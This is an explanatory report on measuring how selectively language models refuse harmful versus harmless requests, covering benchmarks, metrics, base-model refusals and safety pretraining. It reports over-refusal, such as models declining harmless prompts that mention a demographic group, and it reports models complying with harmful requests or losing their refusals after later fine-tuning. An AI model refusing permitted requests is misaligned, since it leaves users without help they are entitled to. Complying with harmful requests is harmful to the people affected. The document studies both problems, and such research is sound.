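# Refusal calibration in language models without dedicated safety tuning, and how far refusal training closes the gap on harmful requests

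## What refusal calibration means and how it is measured

Refusal calibration is how closely the requests a language model declines match those it should decline. A well-calibrated model refuses to tell a user how to kill a person but will explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Some models err by helping with fraud or violence, and some by refusing harmless questions because of one alarming word. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTEST*, use "well-calibrated" in this sense, for models that comply with safe prompts and, in most applications, refuse unsafe ones. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually refers to stated probabilities, so a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests this second property and doesn't measure which requests a model declines.

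### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, nowadays totaling trillions of word fragments. The result is a base model, which continues text. Developers have not yet trained it to follow or decline instructions, though it sometimes produces a refusal anyway.

Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example requests with the desired answers. Many developers then train the model on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the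 reward model and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work from early research on learning rewards from human comparisons to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that combined SFT with RLHF.

Dedicated safety tuning uses the same methods, but with examples or rewards chosen to make the model decline harmful requests. Its core is refusal training, usually on harmful requests paired with refusals. Chang and colleagues also describe more elaborate versions. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles, then trains on the revisions. In Safe RLHF, a reward model scores helpfulness, a separate cost model scores harm, and training maximises helpfulness subject to a safety constraint.

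A general-purpose tuned model has gone through instruction tuning with no stage or data set aimed at safety. Such a model may help with a burglary because its training rewards doing what a request asks. A harmful request looks like any other, so the model naturally generalises to complying with it. Kim and Kim (2026) write in *Refuse without Refusal* that developers add safety training because optimising helpfulness alone can increase compliance with harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues recount that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

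### Two rates and the difference between them

The harmful refusal rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The benign refusal rate, B, is the share of harmless requests that it declines; researchers also call this over-refusal, false refusal or exaggerated safety. H means little alone, since a program that answers every message with "no" gets a perfect score. Subtracting one rate from the other gives selectivity:

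J = H − B

J is 1 when a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. It is 0 when the model refuses both at the same rate, whether that rate is 0% or 100%. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes J geometrically as the height of a model's point above the diagonal chance line on a plot of H against B.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts and found overall refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, with a J of 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

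J carries a value judgement because it weights one point of H and one point of B equally. Röttger and colleagues explicitly do not treat the two errors as equivalent. They think it reasonable for many applications to tolerate some false refusals if the model becomes much safer. A developer who agrees might prefer a model with a somewhat lower J and a higher H, so there is good reason to report both rates alongside the difference.

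### Refusing more and telling apart better

A model's H can rise because the model is readier to refuse anything or because it is better at recognising harm. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the model, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. The evidence for harmless requests forms one bell curve, and the evidence for harmful requests forms another further to the right. Lowering the threshold raises both H and B, whereas better recognition of harm moves the curves further apart, so H can rise while B stays the same.

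The distance between the curves, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity d′ (read "d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimators, which in the notation used here are:

d′ = z(H) − z(B)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(B)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

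Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, show that c and d′ move separately. They gave 13 models the same user requests and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Average c was 0.506 with vague safety instructions, 0.435 with explicit ones, and 0.363 with explicit ones that included a default for doubtful cases, so the models refused more readily at each step. Average d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41), and most of its variation came from differences between models. The experiment tested only prompts, and training might work differently, but it shows how a developer can raise H without improving discrimination.

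### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests three models on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The figures are invented.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | H | B | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60 | 5 | 30% | 2% | 28 points | 1.5 |
| Safety-tuned | 190 | 75 | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 2.2 |
| Reference | 186 | 15 | 93% | 6% | 87 points | 3.0 |

Measured by H alone, safety tuning closes the whole gap between the untuned model and the reference model, and overshoots the reference by two points. Measured by J, it closes 37 of the gap's 59 points, or about 63%. Measured by d′, it closes only about 43% of the gap.

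J and d′ give different results because lowering the threshold can raise J without changing d′. If the untuned model kept its d′ of 1.5 but refused more readily, its J would rise from 28 points to a peak of about 56 and then fall. If it refused 95% of harmful requests, it would also refuse about 55% of harmless ones. So, if the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, up to 28 points of the 37-point gain in J could have come from a lower threshold, and at least nine required better discrimination.

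All of these numbers are less reliable than they look. With test sets this small, the tuned model's J of 65 has a margin of error of about six points. The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have equal spread, and it cannot be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the common correction of adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A model that refuses all 200 harmful prompts then gets a z(H) of about 2.8, while a model that refuses all of 2,000 gets about 3.5, so when a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, d′ partly reflects the size of the test set. It also depends on how hard the prompts are, so d′ values from different benchmarks are not comparable.

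### The test sets

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, all single English sentences that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. The safe prompts, such as one asking how to kill weeds, are harmless requests that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. Most of the unsafe prompts are safe ones with a few words changed to make them plainly harmful.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach at scale. It used one language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. The resulting dataset has 80,000 safe prompts, plus 600 toxic ones. A "hard" subset of about 1,000 safe prompts includes only those that at least three leading models had refused, so high values of B on that subset are partly due to how the prompts were selected.

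Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built OKTest in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They collected over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions around them, and checked the results by hand. OKTest has 300 test questions and 50 held-out ones, all harmless, so it measures only B.

AdvBench and HarmBench measure H. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) describes AdvBench as a list of 520 harmful behaviours written as instructions. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many of its prompts differ only superficially. HarmBench has 400 text items: 200 direct requests, 100 with a longer context and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. The original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods, whereas the HELM Safety leaderboard puts them to models directly, according to the *HarmBench* page from AIMS, a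 Stanford lab. HarmBench scores for plain requests are therefore not interchangeable with scores for disguised ones.

HarmBench also mixes different behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the answers of 81 models from that leaderboard, item by item. Their best statistical model with a single ability, which treats refusing harm as one general tendency, had a prediction error of 0.322, against 0.258 for a model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items. They also found that almost every model passes almost every item in the harmful half of XSTest, so that half no longer separates current models much. Among recent models, XSTest is therefore more informative about B than about H.

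The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. Shi and colleagues tested seven models on ordinary questions from two question-answering collections and saw no refusals. On OKTest, the same models refused 31.6% of prompts on average. A B value of 30% on lookalikes therefore comes from a stress test, and most users would see far fewer false refusals.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

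Röttger and colleagues had people read every answer and label it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, a model might decline to discuss "killing" time at an airport but then list ways to pass the time. Annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of answers, depending on the model. Reading thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so most researchers automate the labeling.

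Phrase matching is a simple way to detect refusals. A program looks for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", usually near the start of the answer; the version in *INSEP* (2026) checks the first 150 characters for 23 phrases. It can work well on models with standard refusals. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's labels by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. It also makes predictable mistakes. When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the pet, and the program counted this as a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) reports the same error with sympathetic replies to medical questions. The method can also miss refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes answers that start by complying and decline later, which a check of the opening words misses. Base models are a particular problem because they do not reliably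 produce the stock phrases, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out.

The alternative is a judge, a model or trained classifier that reads the answer and labels it. Judges handle varied wording better but fail in other ways. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it declined to label 11 of the most harmful answers because of its own safety training. They also compared scoring methods on Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had safety tuning, and Mistral's first instruction-tuned 7B model, which its developer called intentionally unmoderated. Llama 2 refused more unsafe prompts under every method, but the size of the gap varied. By human count, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 76 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the Mistral model did. Phrase matching put the gap at 90.5 points, mostly because it missed the Mistral model's less standard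 refusals, and the GPT-4 judge put it at 58.5, mostly because it missed some of Llama 2's.

Judge models agree much more about refusals than about harm. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judge models from different families to label answers from 21 models. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. Most of the disagreement concerned answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

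The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is often used in place of H. The two need not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor help. Weak or damaged models, for example, sometimes produce gibberish or repeat a phrase endlessly. Suppose the untuned model in the example above refused 60 of the 200 harmful requests, gave harmful answers to 110 and garbled replies to 30. Its H is 30% and its ASR is 55%. Counting every reply that isn't harmful as a refusal would wrongly put H at 45%. *INSEP* avoids this error by having its judge assess separately whether each reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts an answer.

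Researchers have no common rule for the other in-between cases. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts an empty answer as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague deflection as a refusal, but labels a clarifying question "ambiguous" when the request was harmless and unclear. How a study labels clarifying questions can greatly affect its refusal rate. In the system-prompt experiment by Gupta and Tanwisuth, the judge labelled about a third of all answers as clarifying questions and about a sixth as refusals, so counting both as refusals would have roughly tripled the refusal rate. A human rater agreed with the judge on only 72 of 105 final labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

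### Refusals hidden in ordinary training data

The training of language models without dedicated safety tuning usually still includes some safety data. People or language models write the answers in instruction data, and a safety-tuned chatbot used for this will decline some of the requests. Unless someone filters out those refusals, the next model learns to copy them.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, went looking for refusals in public instruction-tuning and RLHF data. They began with a small set that they had picked out by hand and with a language model, searched for entries of similar meaning, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the process. They ended up with more than 8,600 refusals that human annotators had sorted into categories. Many have nothing to do with harm. Besides "should not" refusals, on grounds such as law or privacy,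 there are "cannot" refusals, where the assistant lacks a skill, a piece of information or the ability to produce an image. Both often open with the same words, so a model could plausibly pick up a general habit of declining from examples that were never about safety, although the data set alone cannot show that this happens.

Outsiders usually cannot check how much of this material a released model saw. The unmoderated Mistral model still fully refused 23.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and Röttger and colleagues could not trace the source of these refusals because neither Mistral nor Meta had published details of their training data. Kim and Kim address the problem by starting from base models and adding a known mixture of 1,024 examples from a cleaned general instruction set and 256 safety examples. If an experiment starts from a finished chat model, borrowed refusals may already have raised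 the model's H. The measured gain from safety tuning would then understate the total contribution of safety data.

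## Pretrained models: how much they refuse before any tuning

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, found that three base models refused about half of harmful requests on average, before any fine-tuning. Researchers have often assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, because pretraining just teaches them to continue text from the web. If the finding holds more widely, models already refuse many harmful requests before refusal training, and some of what that training appears to teach is already in the model.

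### Three base models and their chat versions

Kissane and colleagues compared three base models with chat models built on them. They paired Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, Google's Gemma 2 9B with Gemma 2 9B IT, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) They gave all six models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted an answer as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry", and also looked through the answers by hand as a sanity check.

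The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. J, the difference between the two rates, is 45 points for the base models and 87 for the chat models, so before any tuning the base models were roughly half as selective by this measure. These averages give a d′ of roughly 1.8 for the base models and 3.2 for the chat models. If tuning had only lowered the threshold for refusing, a chat model that refused 90% of harmful requests would also have refused about 29% of harmless ones. The actual figure was about 3%, so in this comparison the chat models were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

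These numbers have three limitations. The harmless requests were ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the test was unlikely to detect over-refusal. Phrase matching probably missed some of the base models' refusals, and if so, the true gap is smaller than 42 points. With 100 requests per model, each rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points.

A low B doesn't make a base model helpful, either. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), people rated four other base models' answers to ordinary instructions and found at least 94% of them unacceptable, usually because the model had not produced a proper answer. Base models probably also fail to properly answer many of the harmless requests they "accept", and some of the harmful ones.

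*SafeEvo* (2026) reports a similar range of refusal rates, 15% to 48%, for pretrained-only models on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests.

### How far the prompt sets the rate

A base model has no built-in conversation format, so a researcher who wants an answer has to write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow. The details of that prompt matter a lot. Qwen's base model worked with the chat version's format unchanged. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until Kissane and colleagues relabelled the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and adjusted the punctuation. For LLaMA 1, they removed Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a polite AI assistant, because that description alone might have led the base model to refuse.

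In the comments on the post, a reader reasonably suspected that companies had quietly given their "base" models some safety tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, an older family of models with public training data. In the follow-up test, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and 100% when the prompt also included Vicuna's introduction.

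That introduction specifies "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and doesn't mention harm. Yet adding it raised H by 87 points, about twice the average difference between the base and chat models. Many of the new refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model replies that it doesn't understand the request or can't fulfil it. Without a B for the same prompt, we can't tell from the 100% how selective the refusals were.

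Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into their exact rates. It seems safe to conclude that base models refuse a fair number of harmful requests under some reasonable prompts. It is much less clear that any single percentage describes a base model's refusal rate, and a claim that safety tuning added so many points of H depends heavily on how the researchers prompted the untuned model.

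### The refusal direction

A base model and its chat version could behave similarly but through different internal processes. Kissane and colleagues compared these processes using the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had described in chat models earlier in 2024.

As a language model reads a text, it represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. At a chosen layer, a researcher averages the activations over a set of harmful instructions, does the same for harmless instructions, and subtracts:

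r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The result, r, points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Arditi and colleagues had found that this one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Kissane and colleagues computed r separately for each base and chat model from 32 pairs of instructions, then checked whether a direction from the chat model also worked in the base model.

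Adding r worked in base models, at least for producing refusals. Adding a multiple of r to their activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also started refusing harmless requests from Alpaca. Adding r therefore works much like lowering the threshold for refusal.

A converse test in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 showed that the base models' refusals depended on the same direction as the chat models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat tuning strengthened a mechanism that these models already had. *SafeEvo* also traces refusal in pretrained-only models to "refusal circuits" that hold less than 1% of a model's parameters. Each extracted circuit refused every BeaverTails request when run in isolation. Those requests are all harmful, so the result shows that the circuits can produce refusals, but not that they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless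 ones.

The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Adding the direction r still produced refusals, but a direction computed from the base model often produced claims of incompetence instead. Removing the direction failed to stop refusals in the base model, and in Vicuna it worked only with Vicuna's own direction. Either LLaMA 1's refusals don't depend on a single direction, or the method didn't find the right one.

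The direction also helps to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a request's harmfulness can still be read from a model's internal representations after later training has weakened its refusals.

### Did the base models learn this from chatbots?

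The most obvious objection is that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 might refuse because their training text included refusals from a safety-tuned chatbot, which they learned to imitate. In that case, the "untuned" models would have received a little safety training by accident. Both models came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people have posted a great many chatbot conversations online since that release, including refusals.

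Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because its training data is unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. Meta collected all of its web text before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and the other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the mixture. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia refused 13%. Meta's Llama 2 7B base model, whose knowledge ends in September 2022, also refuses, according to correspondence that Kissane and colleagues cite. Models evidently don't need ChatGPT transcripts to learn to refuse, since people also refuse requests in ordinary writing.

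But the LLaMA 1 result answers only part of the objection. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising, and the two models seemed to produce them by different means. Chatbot text could still explain why refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 sound like a chat model's and depend on the same direction. The difference could also arise because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction, or because developers have changed their pretraining methods since, and one older model isn't enough to separate these explanations.

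At least one recent base model is known to have refusals in its training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its Olmo 3 models, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, collected 1,800 documents from it in which a paragraph starts with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". The documents came from both general pretraining and mid-training, a later stage with more selected and synthetic text. The Olmo-3-7B base model refused all eight times it was asked how to commit a massacre. One answer began much as a commercial chatbot's would, with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that".

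### What the first words of an answer change

If base models can already refuse, tuning might need to change only how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful. Then they repeated the test, starting each answer with a refusal phrase and having the model write the rest.

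Without a refusal phrase, 68.6% of pretrained Llama 2's answers and 85.4% of pretrained Gemma's were harmful. The other answers were not necessarily refusals. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With shorter phrases they were higher, but never above 16.4%. The safety-tuned versions of the two models had harmful rates of 0% and 2.1% without any phrase.

Once a base model starts a refusal, it nearly always continues it. Qi and colleagues think current safety tuning takes advantage of this. They compared the probabilities that tuned and base models assign to each word of a harmful answer, and found that these differed most over the first few words and much less afterwards. If they are right, much of refusal training simply makes a few opening phrases more likely.

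Their test used only harmful instructions, but a model that starts every answer with an apology will presumably refuse harmless requests too. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of request. They gave the Olmo-3-7B base model the XSTest prompts, sampled eight answers to each, and had a trained classifier label refusals and harmful content separately. They ran the test with no fixed opening to the answer and with several short ones. J and d′ in the table are calculated from their rates.

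| Opening | H | B | J | d′ | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 51 points | 1.8 | 27.3% |
| Apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 10 points | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| "Okay" in a new paragraph | 81.9% | 4.2% | 78 points | 2.6 | 0.2% |
| "Okay" with different spacing | 38.3% | 9.2% | 29 points | 1.0 | 42.4% |

In the first row, the untuned model refused more than half of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 5.5% of its safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones. This is better evidence of selective refusal than the 3% refusal rate that Kissane and colleagues found on ordinary requests.

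As in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the apology nearly eliminated harmful answers, but only by making the model refuse almost every request. Measuring only harmful answers would make this look like a complete success.

Opening the response with "Okay" in a new paragraph raised H by about 26 points and lowered B slightly. Wang and colleagues had originally picked this opening because it improved the model's mathematics. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" is the first word of 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, texts in which a model works through a problem before answering it. With this opening, the base model first reasons about what the user is asking, and in the massacre example it describes the question as serious and illegal before it declines. The opening raised d′ from about 1.8 to 2.6 without further training, whereas the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth compared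 moved the threshold and left d′ nearly unchanged.

The effect is fragile, though. The same word with different spacing lowered H to 38.3% and raised the share of harmful answers above that of the model with no opening. The benefit also did not carry over to the two Qwen3 base models that Wang and colleagues tried, where "Okay" in a new paragraph reduced refusals of unsafe prompts. Apologies worked much the same way in both families. The effect of a particular opening apparently depends on the training texts in which it appeared, so it is risky to generalise from Olmo's selective refusals to base models as a group.

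### Learning refusals without the requests

An, Kim and Kim tested what pretraining provides by training base models on only the answers from instruction data, a method they call response tuning. The answers include some refusals, but the training data contains none of the requests that prompted them. If a model trained this way refuses the right requests, its ability to match refusals to harmful requests must come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

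The safety experiment used 1,000 answers from one of three instruction sets (Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA) and added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from an existing safety data set. The refusals explained why the assistant was declining, but again without the request. The comparison models were the same base models trained on the full pairs of requests and responses. In the table below, H is the average over four sets of harmful requests, and B comes from the safe half of XSTest. A language model labelled the refusals, and it got 98% right in a check on 120 answers, half of them deliberately tricky.

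| Base model | Answers from | H, no added refusals, answers only | H, 500 refusals, answers only | H, 500 refusals, full pairs | B, 500 refusals, answers only | B, 500 refusals, full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 42% | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dolly | 19% | 65% | 93% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | LIMA | 24% | 72% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 39% | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
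| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 43% | 71% | 92% | 22% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LIMA | 38% | 85% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Alpaca | 21% | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Dolly | 18% | 39% | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | LIMA | 24% | 41% | 69% | 4% | 9% |

An and colleagues describe the refusal rates from training on answers alone as approaching those of models trained on full pairs. That is fair for Gemma-2-9B with Alpaca, where the gap is four points, but too generous for Mistral, where it reaches 48. Averaged over the nine rows, training on answers alone raises H from 30% to 64%, and training on full pairs raises it to 86%. Answers alone thus give a large part of the benefit. Showing the model which requests the refusals belong to adds another 22 points of H with no visible increase in false refusals, since B averages about 19% either way.

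Individual rows are noisy. Mistral with LIMA answers refused 60% of harmful requests after training with 100 refusals but only 41% with 500. Answers alone beat full pairs in only one row, Llama-3.1-8B with LIMA. B was also more than twice as high in that row, so the model may simply have become more likely to refuse.

The ordinary answers used in training can greatly affect how often a model refuses. Without any added refusals, Gemma-2-9B refused 74% of XSTest's unsafe prompts when trained on answers from Alpaca, compared with 13% for Dolly. This is probably because refusals or cautious phrasing carried over from GPT-4, which wrote the answers in the version of Alpaca used here, whereas people wrote Dolly's. The choice of answers also changes how much the 500 added refusals seem to achieve. On XSTest alone, J for Gemma-2-9B trained on answers rose from 2 points to 58 with Dolly, but only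 from 57 to 59 with Alpaca, where the added refusals raised H and B by similar amounts.

An and colleagues acknowledge that the base models could have seen conversations in the right format during pretraining, since the developers don't disclose their data. But they point out that the untuned models rarely gave usable answers. They also repeated their main experiment on instruction following with OLMo-7B, an earlier open model whose pretraining data, according to its developers, contain no such text. This evidence concerns the conversation format and doesn't rule out chatbot refusals in the web text of the four main models.

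### Putting safety data into pretraining

Developers can also deliberately add refusals to pretraining text instead of relying on those that appear by accident. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) with SafeLM, a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and rewrote risky passages to explain the danger. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which one speaker declines the other's harmful request, and into essays on why the harmful behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a special tag into unsafe passages. When the model answers, a search procedure called SafeBeam looks one step ahead and discards the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

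The abstract gives the result as a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. That isn't a comparison of base models. Maini and colleagues measured those rates after they had given the models safety tuning and then further training on harmless mathematics problems, and the lower figure includes SafeBeam. The full set of results looks like this:

| ASR | Base model | After safety tuning | After later mathematics training |
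|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

For the base models, the new data lower the score by about 15 points, and SafeBeam lowers it by another 17. Maini and colleagues tested these models on harmful requests rewritten as text to complete, because base models handle those more naturally than questions. The scores are therefore not H, and an off-topic completion counts as safe.

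The middle column is the most relevant to the effect of refusal training. Ordinary safety tuning brought the standard model down to 1.6%, so safety pretraining could improve on it by at most 1.6 points. Safety pretraining shows an advantage only in the last column, after the mathematics training had undone much of the safety tuning.

Training on only the safest web text gave a final attack success rate of 43.8%, five percentage points higher than training on everything. Adding the rewritten passages brought it down to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1% and the essays to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

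The effect on harmless requests is less certain. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless prompts on controversial or harmful-sounding topics and saw no increase in refusals, but they mention a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeLM complied with almost no plainly stated harmful requests, but its attack success rate (ASR) rose above 75% after further training on harmful examples. The paper's own method inserts a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after every passage of the pretraining text. It held the ASR to 7% after the same kind of training, but only when the developer mixed a few of the original tuning examples into the new data and adjusted the prompt format. Without those two measures, the ASR reached 79.5%.

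Li and colleagues also built a small artificial world of drug effects to test filtering under controlled conditions. A model that had never seen text on how to cause a harmful outcome could still work out how from harmless facts about side effects, and it gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests under attack. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes cut that rate to nearly zero but also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

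## Released models compared: refusal with and without safety tuning

The most obvious way to study the effect of safety tuning is to give the same requests to released models with and without it. Researchers have compared dozens of models on harmful and harmless requests. The models differ enormously, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from safety tuning, because hardly any two released models differ only in their safety tuning.

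### An audit of 21 open models

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights. The audit included models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, as well as smaller models from India, Japan, Korea and the Middle East. Besides OR-Bench and XSTest, it used ToxiGen, a machine-generated set of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The models produced more than seven million answers, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

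The audit's over-refusal rate is B. Its harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer, or the attack success rate for mostly plain requests. A model can answer a toxic prompt safely without refusing, so subtracting this rate from 100% gives only an upper bound on H, and therefore on J. The table shows OR-Bench results for eight of the models.

| Model | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts | B | Highest possible J |
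|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.00% | 0.32% | 100 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% | 99 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.36% | 0.26% | 95 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00% | 7.88% | 92 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | 89 points |
| Mistral-7B | 13.79% | 0.04% | 86 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | 70 points |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% | 48 points |

Llama-3-8B gave about two unsafe answers to some 600 toxic prompts, but it refused one safe prompt in nine, including a request for help with a website for debatable content and free speech. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused a safe prompt, but gave unsafe answers to nearly a third of the toxic ones. The two errors do not always trade off against each other, since Qwen-2.5-7B made almost none of either kind and Airavata made many of both.

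The two error rates had a correlation of −0.032 across all the models. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate essentially does not predict how often it will comply with harmful requests. That is probably too strong, because the result depends heavily on Airavata. When recalculated from the OR-Bench results for 22 models, the correlation is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. With so few models, −0.38 could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if stronger refusal training led to fewer harmful answers and more false refusals.

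The harmful-compliance figures are also the less reliable of the two sets, because the audit's two judges often disagreed about harm. Both judges were among the audited models.

B varies considerably with the test set. Llama-3-8B refused 17.1% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, 11.1% in OR-Bench, 4.2% in XSTest and 2.8% in BOLD. Teuken, a European model, refused 32.3% in ToxiGen but only 4.6% in OR-Bench. Mentioning a demographic group is sometimes enough to trigger a refusal. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people.

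### Mistral's 7B model

Few developers say outright that they left out safety tuning. Mistral came close when it called its first 7B instruction-tuned model intentionally unmoderated. Kim and Kim tested a later version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, in September 2026 and found that it complied with about 70% of harmful requests. Their judge labeled each response as either compliance or refusal, so H was about 30%.

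This seems to conflict with the audit, in which Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to only 13.8% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and 2% of XSTest's. The prompts differ, the model versions may too, and the labels probably also matter. If an answer goes along with a harmful request but provides nothing dangerous, Kim and Kim can count it as compliance, while the audit can count it as safe compliance. The 70% figure is more informative about how often a model declines.

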